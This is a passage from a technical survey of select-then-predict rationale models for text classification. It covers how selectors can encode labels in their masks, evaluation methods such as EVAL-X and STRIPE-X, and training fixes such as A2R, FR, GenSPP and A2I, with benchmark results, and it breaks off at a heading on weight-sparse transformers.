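A second lemma concerns features that only determine which other features matter, which Jethani and colleagues call control flow features. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients who arrive at a hospital with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, an image of the heart helps to predict whether the patient will die. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray could be more useful. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the label follows such a decision tree, and each final branch uses a different set of features,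 the best joint solution leaves out the control flow features.

The proof compares a selector that keeps troponin and the relevant image with one that keeps only the image. The kind of image selected shows whether troponin was abnormal, so both selectors lead to equally good predictions. The second selector has a smaller penalty, so it scores better overall. A doctor would then see a heart scan as the explanation, without the blood test that made the scan relevant. This seems a more serious problem in practice than the one-feature code, because a heart scan looks like a sensible selection.

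To show that the first problem can occur, Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on the MNIST digits and let it select only one pixel per image. It classified 96.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw the whole image. No single pixel contains that much information about a digit, so the selector must have encoded the class in the pixel's position.

Both lemmas describe the best possible solution, which training may not find, so encoding differs from the failures in which joint training gets stuck at a bad solution. The lemmas also need adjusting for models with a set selection rate. Training HardKuma with a 10% target doesn't push its selection down to one word. But there are about 10<sup>19</sup> ways to choose 14 words from a 145-word review, so the selection has far more room for a code, and the training loss is no lower for informative words than for a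 code that works equally well.

Encoding would not show up as suspiciously good accuracy either. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that a selection made without access to the true label can't predict that label better, on average, than the full input does, because the selector has no information about the label beyond what is in the text.

### Looking for codes in trained text models

Experiments can partly test whether text models encode their decisions in their masks in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trained a recurrent network to predict a model's decisions from its masks, without the words. The table gives the percentage of decisions it predicted correctly. A dash means they could not get the training to converge.

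| Dataset | Random guessing | 2016 model | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences, two classes | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| News | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Clinical trials | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |

The masks carry information about the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict HardKuma's decisions on news using only the length of the selected text and its counts of capital letters and certain punctuation marks. They predicted 47.7% of the decisions correctly, compared with 41.4% when they used the same counts from the full text.

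They acknowledge that none of this proves that the predictor uses these signals. A selector that chose words only for their content would also produce masks that correlate with the answer if, say, sports stories tend to mention the sport in the first few words. Beating random guessing is also weak evidence, because a mask reveals the length of the text, and length alone may help predict the answer.

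However, these models probably don't encode their decisions mainly in the positions they select. If HardKuma's news model did this, as the one-pixel digit classifier does, another network should be able to predict most of its decisions from the masks. That network got 42% right, while news classifiers of this kind usually reach around 90%. The test can't detect the harder case described by Zheng and colleagues, because there the signal is in the words.

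FRESH leaks less than the 2016 model on three of the four datasets. This makes sense, because its selector is trained separately and so isn't rewarded for encoding the label in its selection. But FRESH's importance scores come from a classifier that reads the full text, so it is close to the harder case by design.

### Predictors that never see the selector's masks

A code works only if the predictor learns it, and it learns it by training on the selector's masks. Jethani and colleagues therefore propose to test selections with a separate predictor, called EVAL-X, that trains on random masks:

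$$\max\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim \text{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\big[\log q_{\text{eval}}(y\mid m(x,r))\big]$$

EVAL-X trains on inputs whose features are kept or dropped at random, independently of the input. A random mask carries no information about the label, so EVAL-X cannot learn to infer the label from the mask's pattern. It can at best estimate the probability of each label from the values of the remaining features. To test a selector, researchers feed its selections to EVAL-X and compare the accuracy with that of the selector's own predictor. If EVAL-X is much less accurate, this suggests that the selector's predictor relied on the pattern.

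REAL-X applies the same idea during training. Its predictor trains only on random masks, and its selector learns to choose as few features as possible from which that predictor can still give the right answer. As a control, Jethani and colleagues also trained BASE-X, which has the same penalty and gradient estimator as REAL-X but trains its two networks jointly. On the digits, they chose the sparsest version of each method whose accuracy stayed within 5% of the full-image network's:

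| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's selections give an accuracy under EVAL-X hardly better than guessing among ten digits. BASE-X and REAL-X make the most informative comparison because they differ only in how the predictor is trained, and REAL-X's accuracy under EVAL-X is 30 points higher.

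The evaluation favors REAL-X, which trains against the same kind of predictor as EVAL-X. EVAL-X may also be unreliable for very small selections. Its training keeps each of the 784 pixels with probability one half, which leaves about 392 pixels and almost never fewer than 300, so it isn't trained on images of one pixel. This doesn't explain L2X's poor result, because no predictor can identify a digit from one pixel, but it could exaggerate the drop for other sparse methods. The problem is small when the input has few features. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with 2,048 separate networks, one for every subset of 11 features, and found that EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores but ranked the methods almost the same way.

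Those 11 features came from synthetic data that tested the second lemma. The sign of the eleventh feature determined which of two formulas produced the label, and each formula used its own set of the other ten. REAL-X always selected the eleventh feature. The joint methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the method and the dataset. According to the lemma, they should never select it. Jethani and colleagues attributed the difference to imperfect training and, for L2X, to a limit that allowed an extra feature. But REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7% of its selections on the first of the three datasets, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

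The third experiment used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half from patients with an enlarged heart. Every method reached at least 73% accuracy with its own predictor, against 78% for a network that saw the full image. Under EVAL-X, accuracy fell close to chance for L2X (54.0%), INVASE (52.3%) and BASE-X (51.7%), while REAL-X did better. Jethani and colleagues then showed two radiologists the selections for 50 X-rays in random order and asked them to rank the methods by whether the selected regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. The average rank was 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. The radiologists clearly preferred REAL-X, but their rankings measure plausibility, so the evidence for faithfulness comes from the EVAL-X scores.

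Those scores can fail to detect that a selection was made without using the classifier's reasons. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues showed this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), with a test very close to the harder case of Zheng and colleagues. They took a film review classifier with an accuracy of 92.5% and, using only the predicted label for each review, kept the words most typical of that label in the training data. EVAL-X reached an accuracy of 83.7% with ten words per review and 92.4% with 100. Hsia and colleagues count a drop of more than ten points as detection, so both selections pass.

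EVAL-X would detect the first-word trick but misses the disguised version. Words like "gorgeous" are evidence for a positive label, and EVAL-X was arguably only meant to check this. But that check does not show whether those words influenced the prediction.

### A definition of encoding

For several years, researchers identified encoding by example. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supply a formal definition. Let v be a set of features, a their values, and E<sub>v</sub> a variable that is 1 if the selector chose exactly this set and 0 otherwise. The selection encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

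$$y\ \not\perp\ E_v\ \mid\ x_v=a$$

A selection encodes information about the label if someone who already knows the values of the selected features would learn more about the label from the fact that the selector chose them.

The example used in the proofs needs only three fair coins, a, b and c. The label equals a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. A selector reads c, then shows only a if c is 1 and only b if c is 0.

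Suppose the selection shows a = 1. A reader who knows nothing about the selector assumes that half of the time the label depends on a, and so puts the probability that the label is 1 at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the reader also knows that the selector chose a, they can infer that c is 1, and the probability rises to 0.9. The selection therefore encodes, even though a does matter. It conceals c, a control flow feature. The definition thus covers both the omitted blood test and the one-pixel code.

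EVAL-X, which scores a selection by the average log probability of the true label, gives these results for the coins:

| Selection | EVAL-X score | Encodes? |
|---|---|---|
| c together with the coin that matters | −0.33 | no |
| only the coin that matters | −0.44 | yes |
| always a | −0.61 | no |
| always c | −0.69 | no |

The selection with the best score does not encode, and Puli and colleagues prove that this is true of any selection with the highest possible EVAL-X score. But if the selection can contain only one coin, the selection in the first row is not allowed, and the encoding selection scores highest. Short rationales require this kind of limit. Puli and colleagues also prove that the encoding selection gets the best possible score from ROAR, a test that removes the selected features and retrains a network on the rest.

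This is a problem for REAL-X, which optimises much the same quantity as EVAL-X. Puli and colleagues ran REAL-X with a limit of one input on simulated data with a control flow feature, and its selections matched the encoding selector's on at least 80% of the inputs. They also built images from four patches, in which the colour on the left determined whether the upper or the lower animal picture on the right set the label. Limited to one patch, REAL-X always selected the relevant animal, so it never showed the colour that made that animal relevant. Random masks prevent arbitrary codes, but a tight limit on the number of selected inputs can still push the selector to leave out what its choice depended on.

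Puli and colleagues propose a score, STRIPE-X, that subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is a weight times the mutual information between the label and E<sub>v</sub> given the selected values. This mutual information is zero only if the selection doesn't encode. For the coin selector it is about 0.10, so with their weight of 20 the selector's score drops from −0.44 to about −2.5, far below both one-coin selections that don't encode. They prove that, for a large enough weight, an encoding selection always scores below one that doesn't encode. In practice, learned models have to estimate both parts of the score, and a large weight magnifies errors in the estimated mutual information. Puli and colleagues leave training a selector with STRIPE-X to future work.

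They did use it on the language model Llama 3, which they asked to judge made-up reviews and list all the words its selection was based on. One review was "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by "That is it". Llama 3 listed only "hollow". When the second sentence was instead an instruction to reverse the adjectives, Llama 3 listed only "resplendent". In more than 70% of cases it listed the right adjective but left out the sentence that determined which adjective was right. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, compared with −0.69 for having no information about the input. No one had trained Llama 3 jointly with a predictor or penalised it for long selections, so encoding can occur without the training objective that Jethani and colleagues analysed.

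### Evidence before the decision, or after it

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who see a highlight assume it has a purpose. Readers may take it as a summary, made before anyone had an answer in mind, on which the decision was then based, or as evidence chosen to support a decision already made. The select-then-predict design suggests a summary, but a selector trained on the final task can make the decision before it selects. The model then predicts, selects and predicts again, with the first prediction hidden, so readers can't trust the highlight as either a summary or evidence.

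They give an invented example in which the signal involves no strange pattern. A reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. The model wrongly predicts a negative review because "Iran" often appeared in negative reviews during training. However, its selector has learned to pick the kind of words that human annotators mark, and they avoid giving such a reason, so it passes on "disappointed". A reader sees what looks like an innocent misreading of one word, while the highlight hides the real cause, which is a prejudice. By the definition of Puli and colleagues, this selection encodes, because the choice of "disappointed" makes a negative label more likely than the word alone would.

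The difference matters when someone wants to dispute a decision. In another of their examples, a customer gives a mixed review of a book holder. If the highlight is only the word "nice", the selector has evidently determined the prediction, and no one can tell whether the product's sturdiness played a part. If the highlight includes both the good and bad points, the prediction still depends on the predictor.

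Jacovi and Goldberg propose making the hidden prediction explicit, in an order they call predict, select, verify. The predictor first answers from the full text. A selector then looks for a short set of words, and the predictor has to give the same answer from those words alone. The selected words openly serve as evidence for a decision already made, and accuracy doesn't drop because the answer comes from the full text.

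Many different sets of words can pass this check, so they also ask why the model chose one answer rather than another. Their example is a news item about a software flaw in Siemens phones, which a BERT classifier filed under science and technology instead of business. Without the headline, the classifier got it right. Adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" brought back the mistake, which gives a developer something specific to investigate.

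The new order loses the exclusion guarantee, because every word can influence the full-text prediction. It also wouldn't by itself expose the prejudice about Iran. If "disappointed" alone leads to a negative prediction, the highlight passes the check, regardless of what determined the original prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this, since they promise only that the highlighted words support the answer, not that they include everything that influenced it. A user could test the word "Iran", but only if they already suspected it.

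Zheng and colleagues reject this order. They want the selector to be an "unbiased evidence collector" that finds everything relevant before any decision, and the predictor to weigh that evidence. They also object that texts with most of their words hidden are unlike those the predictor was trained on, so its answer in the verification step may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg had largely anticipated the second objection. They used BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, and included randomly masked texts when they trained it for the task, much as EVAL-X does.

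On the order itself, Zheng and colleagues have the more attractive ideal, but they have no model that meets it. They say one would have to understand the selector to confirm that it is unbiased. The graduate students in their user study could hardly tell a selector's real choices from mismatched ones. Jacovi and Goldberg think a selector could produce an honest summary if it had no access to the final task during training, but they knew of no model built that way.

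## The case for changing how selector and predictor are trained

Zheng and colleagues fault the select-then-predict design itself, but many other researchers consider the design sound and blame the way its two networks train together. Early in training, the selector picks words more or less at random, and the predictor learns to use them as best it can. If the predictor succeeds, training rewards the selector for picking the same words again. On this view, the same two networks could produce good rationales if they were trained differently.

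### A code made of colour words

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) described a failure they called degeneration, in which the selected words carry no information about the label by themselves and match it only because of how the selector chooses them. To produce it, they trained the 2016 model of Lei and colleagues to classify sentences about appearance from beer reviews as positive or negative. They penalised selections of more than 20% of the words or more than three separate pieces.

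The selector mostly kept colour words. From a positive review that mentioned a huge tan head and thick lacing (the foam left on the glass), it kept only "dark-brown/black color". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so a colour word is nearly always available. Yu and colleagues think the networks learned to use some colours to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. This generalised poorly to new reviews, where accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a network that read everything. Their own model reached 80.4% and selected "huge tan" and "thick lacing" instead.

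This evidence is indirect. Drinkers may prefer dark beers to yellow ones, which would make colour weak evidence of the rating rather than a code, and Yu and colleagues call the colour words only a clue. *FR* has a clearer example, a review that complains of stale cereal grains. The 2016 model selects only a hyphen from this review and still correctly predicts a negative rating for smell.

### Predicting the label first and checking the leftovers

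Yu and colleagues suspected that selectors choose badly partly because they have to find evidence for a label they haven't been given. In one of their two remedies, an ordinary classifier first predicts the label from the full text, and the selector uses that prediction to pick words. As they point out, this also makes degeneration easier. The selector can now simply encode the predicted label in its selection, for instance by keeping a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones.

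The other remedy is an adversary, a third network that tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out. A selector that passes on only a hyphen leaves all the real evidence behind, so the adversary does well. The selector's loss therefore includes the term

$$\mathcal L_{\text{gap}}=\max\big(0,\ \mathcal L_{\text{pred}}-\mathcal L_{\text{comp}}+h\big)$$

Here 𝓛<sub>pred</sub> is the predictor's loss on the selected words, 𝓛<sub>comp</sub> is the adversary's loss on the rest, and h is a margin. If h is 0.5, the predictor's loss is 0.3 and the adversary's loss is 0.4, the term adds 0.4 to the selector's loss. If the adversary's loss rises to 0.8, the term falls to zero. This approach is called complement control.

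Yu and colleagues tested both remedies on full beer reviews, with 10% of the words selected, and on the appearance sentences alone. The last column shows the accuracy of a network that sees only the unselected words in the appearance sentences, so lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy, full reviews | Precision, full reviews | Accuracy, appearance sentences | Accuracy from left-out words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
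| 2016 model | 82.1% | 86.1% | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| With adversary | 83.5% | 86.5% | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| With label predicted first | 87.1% | 68.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| With both | 86.2% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 73.6% |

Predicting the label first raises accuracy to 87.1%, close to the 87.6% of a full-text network, but makes the selections much worse. The left-out words predict the label nearly as well as the whole text, so most of the evidence is outside the rationale. The adversary fixes this and lowers accuracy only slightly, but adding it to the 2016 model changes little.

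The adversary also leaves plenty of evidence outside the selection. In the AskUbuntu task of finding similar questions, it raised the score of the selected fifth of the text from 43.6 to 48.6, but the unselected words still scored 46.1. Yu and colleagues attribute this to their training schedule and to the number of informative words in each question.

### Why neither network can leave a bad choice alone

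The same researchers later described a trap that doesn't require a code. In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, they imagine a text with two sentences, of which the selector may pass on one. Sentence 1 is the more informative. Both networks receive the same payoff, which is the prediction loss with a minus sign:

| | Predictor fits sentence 1 | Predictor fits sentence 2 |
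|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | −20 | −2 |

Suppose the selector starts out picking sentence 2 and the predictor has adapted to it, for a payoff of −2. If only the selector changes, the predictor gets a sentence it hasn't adapted to, and the payoff falls to −10. If only the predictor changes, the payoff falls to −20. In this situation, called interlocking, the payoff would rise if both changed together, but gradient training doesn't push either one to change first.

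The trap also shows in the selector's loss. Let p be the probability that the selector picks sentence 1, and let the predictor always respond with the better of its two options. The loss is then

$$L^*(p)=\min\big\{\,p+20(1-p),\ \ 10p+2(1-p)\,\big\}$$

This is 2 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1, but it rises to 7.3 at p = 2/3. A selector that always picks the worse sentence would have to cross this hill to reach the better one, which gradient descent can't do because it only moves downhill.

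In general, this loss is provably concave in the selection probabilities. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight line in p, and the minimum of several lines can only bend downwards. Its low points are therefore at the ends, where the selector always makes the same choice.

The size of the hill depends on the assumption that the predictor can fit only one sentence at a time. If it could fit both, the loss would fall steadily from 2 to 1. But the predictor would first have to train on sentence 1, which it can't do if the selector never picks that sentence. Deterministic selectors such as sparsemax have the same problem, because a sentence with a weight of zero never reaches the predictor.

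### A second predictor with soft attention

Attention gives every sentence some weight, so a predictor that uses it is trained on all of them. The 2021 paper proves that the loss is then convex, so training can't get stuck in a worse local minimum, provided the loss curves strongly enough in the attention weights relative to how much a mismatched predictor raises it. But the best weights usually lie between 0 and 1 rather than at either extreme, and the worse sentence can end up with the larger weight.

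The proposed model, A2R (for "attention-to-rationale"), combines the two. The selector outputs one set of numbers, which serve both as attention weights for an extra predictor and as selection probabilities for the usual one. Both predictors learn the task, and a penalty, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much their predicted probabilities differ. The selector trains on the attention predictor's loss plus this penalty. Only the usual predictor is used at test time, so the exclusion guarantee still holds.

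To test A2R, the researchers caused interlocking on purpose. They trained the predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review for 10 to 20 passes, then started normal training for smell or palate. First sentences are usually about appearance, so they rarely contain the evidence. The F1 scores measure overlap with the annotators' words, out of 100:

| Target and head start | F1, 2016 model | First sentence selected | F1, A2R | First sentence selected |
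|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell, 10 passes | 61.5 | 14.5% | 69.2 | 10.4% |
| Smell, 20 passes | 11.0 | 80.5% | 46.3 | 41.5% |
| Palate, 10 passes | 5.5 | 63.9% | 45.5 | 27.5% |
| Palate, 20 passes | 0.6 | 100% | 0.6 | 97.0% |

In the last row, the 2016 model still classified 75.6% of the reviews correctly, although it always selected a sentence about something else. A2R failed there too. Even when the researchers switched off the link between the predictors, leaving pure soft attention, it selected the first sentence 97.3% of the time. According to the theory, soft attention should not get stuck. The researchers suspect that the predictor had become so confident that its gradients nearly vanished, which would be a separate problem from the hill.

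On ordinary beer reviews, A2R raised the F1 for palate from 51.0 to 58.0 and for smell from 65.9 to 70.0. It made no real difference for appearance, where its developers had seen no severe interlocking. A2R has not improved results on every dataset. Brinner and Zarrieß, who were proposing a method of their own, tested it on 954 invasion biology abstracts, where the task is to identify which of ten hypotheses a paper addresses. A2R's classification score was 0.654, compared with 0.753 for the 2016 design, and its rationales matched the annotations no better.

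### One encoder for both networks

*FR* (short for "folded rationalization") starts from an experiment that gave the two networks of the 2016 model different learning rates. The rationales were usually better when the predictor learned more slowly than the selector, and best when it learned at about a fifth of the selector's rate. A fast predictor has time to adapt to poor selections before the selector improves.

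*FR* uses one recurrent network for both the selector and the predictor, with a small separate output layer for each, instead of tuning two learning rates. The shared network runs once on the full text to choose the words and again on only those words to predict the label, so the exclusion guarantee still holds. Since the predictor's weights are also used to process full texts, it should be harder for them to specialise in hyphens.

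The paper supports this with a proof. It calls a token uninformative if adding it to any part of the text leaves the label probabilities unchanged. At the best solution, adding such a token shouldn't change the selection. The proof infers from this that the token doesn't change the vectors of the other words. A token with no effect on later words must leave the network's running state unchanged. The predictor therefore can't distinguish between selections made up only of such tokens, so it can't use them to tell positive from negative reviews.

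The inference about the vectors is doubtful because the selector reduces each word's vector to a single score. Many different vectors have the same score, so an unchanged selection doesn't imply unchanged vectors. The proof also assumes that training has reached the best solution, but interlocking prevents training from reaching it.

In practice, the shared encoder often helps. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) retested it on three aspects of beer reviews, at three selection rates each. Its F1 was higher than the 2016 model's in seven of the nine cases. At a 20% selection rate, F1 rose from 49.8 to 69.4 for smell but fell from 58.8 to 51.7 for palate.

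### Training the networks apart

If the trap comes from two networks adapting to each other, another option is to stop them from adapting at the same time. FRESH does this by taking its selections from a separate classifier, but then what the predictor learns can't improve the selection. In *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification*, Li, Antognini and Faltings (2022) instead train both networks together, then freeze the predictor and train a new selector, and finally freeze that selector and train the predictor again.

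Their model picks out five passages per beer review, one for each aspect, using only the overall rating as a label. The new selector's training objective pulls passages about the same aspect together and pushes passages about different aspects apart, without using the prediction loss. With short rationales, the average F1 rose from 34.4 to 46.5, and accuracy barely changed (90.9% and 90.6%). The method needs several passages per text, so it doesn't apply to a model with a single rationale.

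Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, object that the networks can still interlock in the first stage. Their own method, GenSPP, never trains the selector by gradient descent. It works like breeding:

1. Create a population of selectors with random weights.
2. For each selector, train a new predictor from scratch on its selections, and score the pair on prediction and on the brevity and continuity of the rationale.
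3. Pair up selectors, favouring those with high scores. Cut each pair's lists of weights at a random point, swap the ends, and add some random noise.
4. Keep half of the next population for the best scorers, fill the rest by a lottery weighted by score, and repeat.

GenSPP gives each selector its own predictor, so a good selector can't lose out because the predictor has adapted to a worse one. It also scores models with a geometric mean, which is harder to game than a sum of losses. A model with perfect predictions and the worst possible rationale scores zero, whereas its average loss would be the same as that of a model halfway good at both.

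Ruggeri and Signorelli tested GenSPP on artificial strings of 20 characters and on HateXplain, a set of social media posts that annotators marked as hateful, offensive or normal. On the posts, GenSPP's F1 for rationales was 42.6, compared with 36.2 for the best of four rivals and 31.2 for *FR*. Its results also varied less between runs, but its classification score was the lowest, at 69.7, compared with 73.9 for the best rival. When they pretrained the selector to signal the label through the first word, *FR*'s rationale score dropped to 7.2. GenSPP, which started with only one such selector in an otherwise random population, recovered fully after 150 generations. In a harder version, the whole starting population consisted of noisy variants of the planted selector. After 100 generations, the classification score there was 66.4, compared with 67.0 with a single planted selector.

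The search took 78 minutes per run on the posts, compared with about 4 for the competing methods, even though the networks were small and no post was longer than 30 tokens. It is unclear whether the search would work for a transformer with millions of weights.

Ruggeri and Signorelli left out the beer and hotel reviews because they found overlap between the training and test data, small test sets, and only one annotation per text. Most of the evidence for the other methods comes from these two collections.

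### Tokens that become informative because something selects them

Liu and colleagues argue that degeneration can arise even if the dataset has no misleading correlations. They trained a selector only to keep about 10% of each beer review, with no prediction objective, so its choices were essentially random. They then trained a predictor to classify smell ratings from these fragments. This predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a predictor given the full text. The full-text predictor was only about 58% accurate when given the same fragments.

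They conclude that the fragments contained little real sentiment and that the first predictor had learned to rely on trivial patterns. The 95% did not carry over to the validation reviews, which fits this reading. It also fits memorisation, since a network can learn thousands of fragments by heart without any help from the selector. The 58% may be too low, because the full-text predictor had never trained on fragments. The experiment does show that a predictor can do well in training on almost anything, so its success is poor feedback for a selector.

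Their theoretical argument is about sampling. Suppose there are 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and every one contains both a full stop and a comma. The presence of a full stop then says nothing about the label:

$$P(\text{positive}\mid\text{full stop})=0.5$$

The predictor, however, doesn't see the reviews. It sees what a particular selector g passes on. If g keeps the full stop from 800 positive and 200 negative reviews, and the comma from the others, then

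$$P(\text{positive}\mid\text{full stop},\,g)=\frac{800}{800+200}=0.8$$

Choosing which examples to show can make two things dependent even if they are independent in the data. The selector can create such a dependence because it processes the whole review and can classify it, at least roughly, as positive or negative. At the start, the split between positive and negative reviews may be only 520 to 480 by chance. The predictor learns this slight imbalance, which rewards the selector for increasing it.

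To find such tokens, Liu and colleagues add an attacker, another selector that tries to make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker only has to pick the full stop from a negative review. If the predictor relies on "delicious", the attacker will rarely find that word in a negative review. With H for the usual classification loss, z for the selector's words and z<sub>a</sub> for the attacker's, training alternates between

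$$\min_{\text{attacker}} H\big(1-y,\,f(z_a)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\text{selector, predictor}} H\big(y,\,f(z)\big)+\min_{\text{predictor}}H\big(\tfrac12,\,f(z_a)\big)$$

The last term trains the predictor to assign 50% probability to each class on whatever input the attacker selects. The method is called A2I, for "attack to inspection and instruction".

The attacker may also neutralise real evidence, because a positive review can contain complaints. Liu and colleagues calculate that if a positive phrase is as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, the predictor will still be at least 75% confident that it is positive. The same calculation applies to a code. If the selector keeps a full stop from every positive review and the attacker picks one from every negative review, the predictor ends up at 75% and still gives the right answer. The attack therefore makes a code less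 rewarding but doesn't rule it out. A phrase that is ten times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones would reach 95%, so under attack the selector does better with real evidence.

In the experiments, the attack seems to work better than this worst case. Against the ordinary 2016 model, the attacker usually managed to flip the answer. After training with A2I, it succeeded about half the time, no better than chance. These are the results on beer reviews with about 10% of the words selected:

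| Aspect | F1, 2016 model | F1, with A2I | Accuracy, 2016 model | Accuracy, with A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 48.8 | 57.8 | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| Smell | 63.7 | 66.6 | 82.9% | 86.3% |
| Palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 84.7% | 86.6% |

F1 also rose by 0.9 to 7.6 points in all six cases with 20% or 30% of the text selected. For the look aspect with 10% selected, adding the attacker to *FR* raised F1 from 50.8 to 57.7. Even a perfect selection could not have scored much above 70 there, because annotators marked 18.5% of the text and only 10% was selected.

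All these text results come from a single random seed. Liu and colleagues argue that consistent gains over twelve settings can't be luck. That is reasonable for the direction of the effect but not for its size, which looks much smaller in a retest by largely the same group. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) averaged five seeds with about 15% of the words selected. For look, A2I raised F1 from 66.5 to 67.1, well within the variation between runs. For smell, it raised F1 from 65.8 to 67.6 and the standard deviation fell from 10.4 to 2.5, so the attack may help mainly by preventing bad runs.

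Liu and colleagues also compared their small recurrent networks with Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They either gave the model two worked examples or fine-tuned it on the labels, and asked it for the rating and the words that supported that rating.

| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, two examples | 15.7 | 20.6 | 16.4 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 60.2 | 59.8 | 50.4 |
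| 2016 model with A2I, 10% selected | 57.8 | 66.6 | 62.0 |
| 2016 model with A2I, 20% selected | 76.2 | 54.5 | 59.7 |

On hotel service, the fine-tuned Llama scored higher, 53.3 against 47.1. Its rationales had no set length, and about half of its answers on some hotel data gave no clear rating, so Liu and colleagues reported no accuracy for it. Llama 3.1 8B was also small for a model released in 2024, so we can infer little from the comparison about what current language models can do. A language model that names its evidence has still read the whole text, so it also can't guarantee that the rest of the text had no effect on its answer.

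### Two alternatives to the usual objective

Liu, Deng and colleagues question the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion, under which the selector is trained to pick whatever best predicts the label. In their example, a review says that the food is delicious and that the writer likes it very much. Either half is enough to predict a positive rating, so once the selector has picked one, adding the other barely improves the prediction. They tested this by mixing annotated evidence with random words from the same beer review. Once evidence made up more than about 60% of the words, raising that share further lowered the prediction loss only slowly.

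Their method, N2R ("norm to rationale"), trains the predictor as usual but gives the selector a different objective:

$$\min_{\text{selector}}\ -\log\lVert \mathrm{Enc}(z)\rVert_2$$

Enc(z) is the vector that the predictor computes from the selected words just before its output layer, and the double bars stand for its length. The idea is that a trained network responds strongly only to the kinds of input it has learned to use. Its weights largely cancel other inputs, so the vector is short. In the mixing experiment, this length kept growing as the share of real evidence rose, and grew fastest when that share was near its highest.

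Over five seeds, N2R raised F1 for look from 66.5 to 72.7 and accuracy from 78.2% to 82.3%. The gains were 2.9 points for smell, 1.8 for hotel service and 4.2 for hotel cleanliness. Adding the prediction objective back improved the rationales further, to an F1 of 75.2 for look.

Brinner and Zarrieß use a single transformer with no separate predictor, so they lose the exclusion guarantee. The loss for the transformer's masks works much like complement control but changes only how the network marks words. The network learns to classify from complete texts, so a bad mask can't distort that training and interlocking can't occur.

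On the biology abstracts, the model classified as well as an ordinary transformer (0.777 versus 0.776). When each method marked as many words as the annotators had, the model's overlap score was 0.416, compared with 0.270 for the 2016 design and 0.509 for a model trained on the annotations.

### Which remedies stop encoding

Brinner and Zarrieß's method is the only one in this section that, like REAL-X, never trains its predictor on the selector's choices, so the predictor has no chance to learn a code from them. The network still marks words after reading the whole text, so it can mark evidence that fits a decision it made for other reasons.

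N2R instead removes the reward for encoding the label in the choice of tokens. The selector's objective ignores whether the prediction is right, so it does not reward keeping full stops for positive reviews and commas for negative ones. A version that adds the prediction objective scores better but restores that reward.

Brinner and Zarrieß credit complement control with solving the problem in part and *FR*'s shared encoder with solving it. Both judgements seem too generous.

 

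Complement control fails on an example from Puli and colleagues with three coins, where coin c determines whether the label follows coin a or coin b. The selector shows only the coin that the label follows. The adversary sees c and the irrelevant coin, so it can't predict the label better than chance. The predictor has learned to infer c from which coin is shown, so it does as well as if it saw all three. The selection therefore meets every condition that Yu and colleagues set, with the largest possible gap between predictor and adversary, even though it leaves out c.

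*FR*'proof doesn't cover this case either, because it concerns only uninformative tokens, and the displayed coin is informative. The attacker in A2I likewise looks for tokens that fit both classes equally well. These three methods make crude codes, such as hyphens and full stops, rarer, but a selector can still use words that look like good evidence as a code.

A2R, the three-stage method and GenSPP target interlocking, which is a different problem from encoding. A new predictor trained from scratch learns a code as readily as an old one. On HateXplain, for example, GenSPP learned to select nothing from posts without hate speech. Ruggeri and Signorelli count this as an advantage over methods with a fixed selection rate, but the predictor can then infer the label from the empty selection, so the selection encodes by Puli and colleagues' definition. An empty rationale may be reasonable for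 a harmless post, which has no abusive words to show, but the reader can't tell whether it is empty because the selector detected no such words or because the selector classified the post on other grounds.

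## The case for sparse weights instead of selected inputs

Even a well-trained select-then-predict model explains only part of its answer. A rationale such as "dull but gorgeous" doesn't show how the predictor weighed "dull" against "gorgeous", because the predictor is still an ordinary, densely connected network.

Some researchers therefore make the computation sparse instead of the input. Their model reads the whole text, but most of its weights are zero, so a person might be able to follow the remaining connections from input to output. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained such models at OpenAI for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

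### Why dense weights are hard to read

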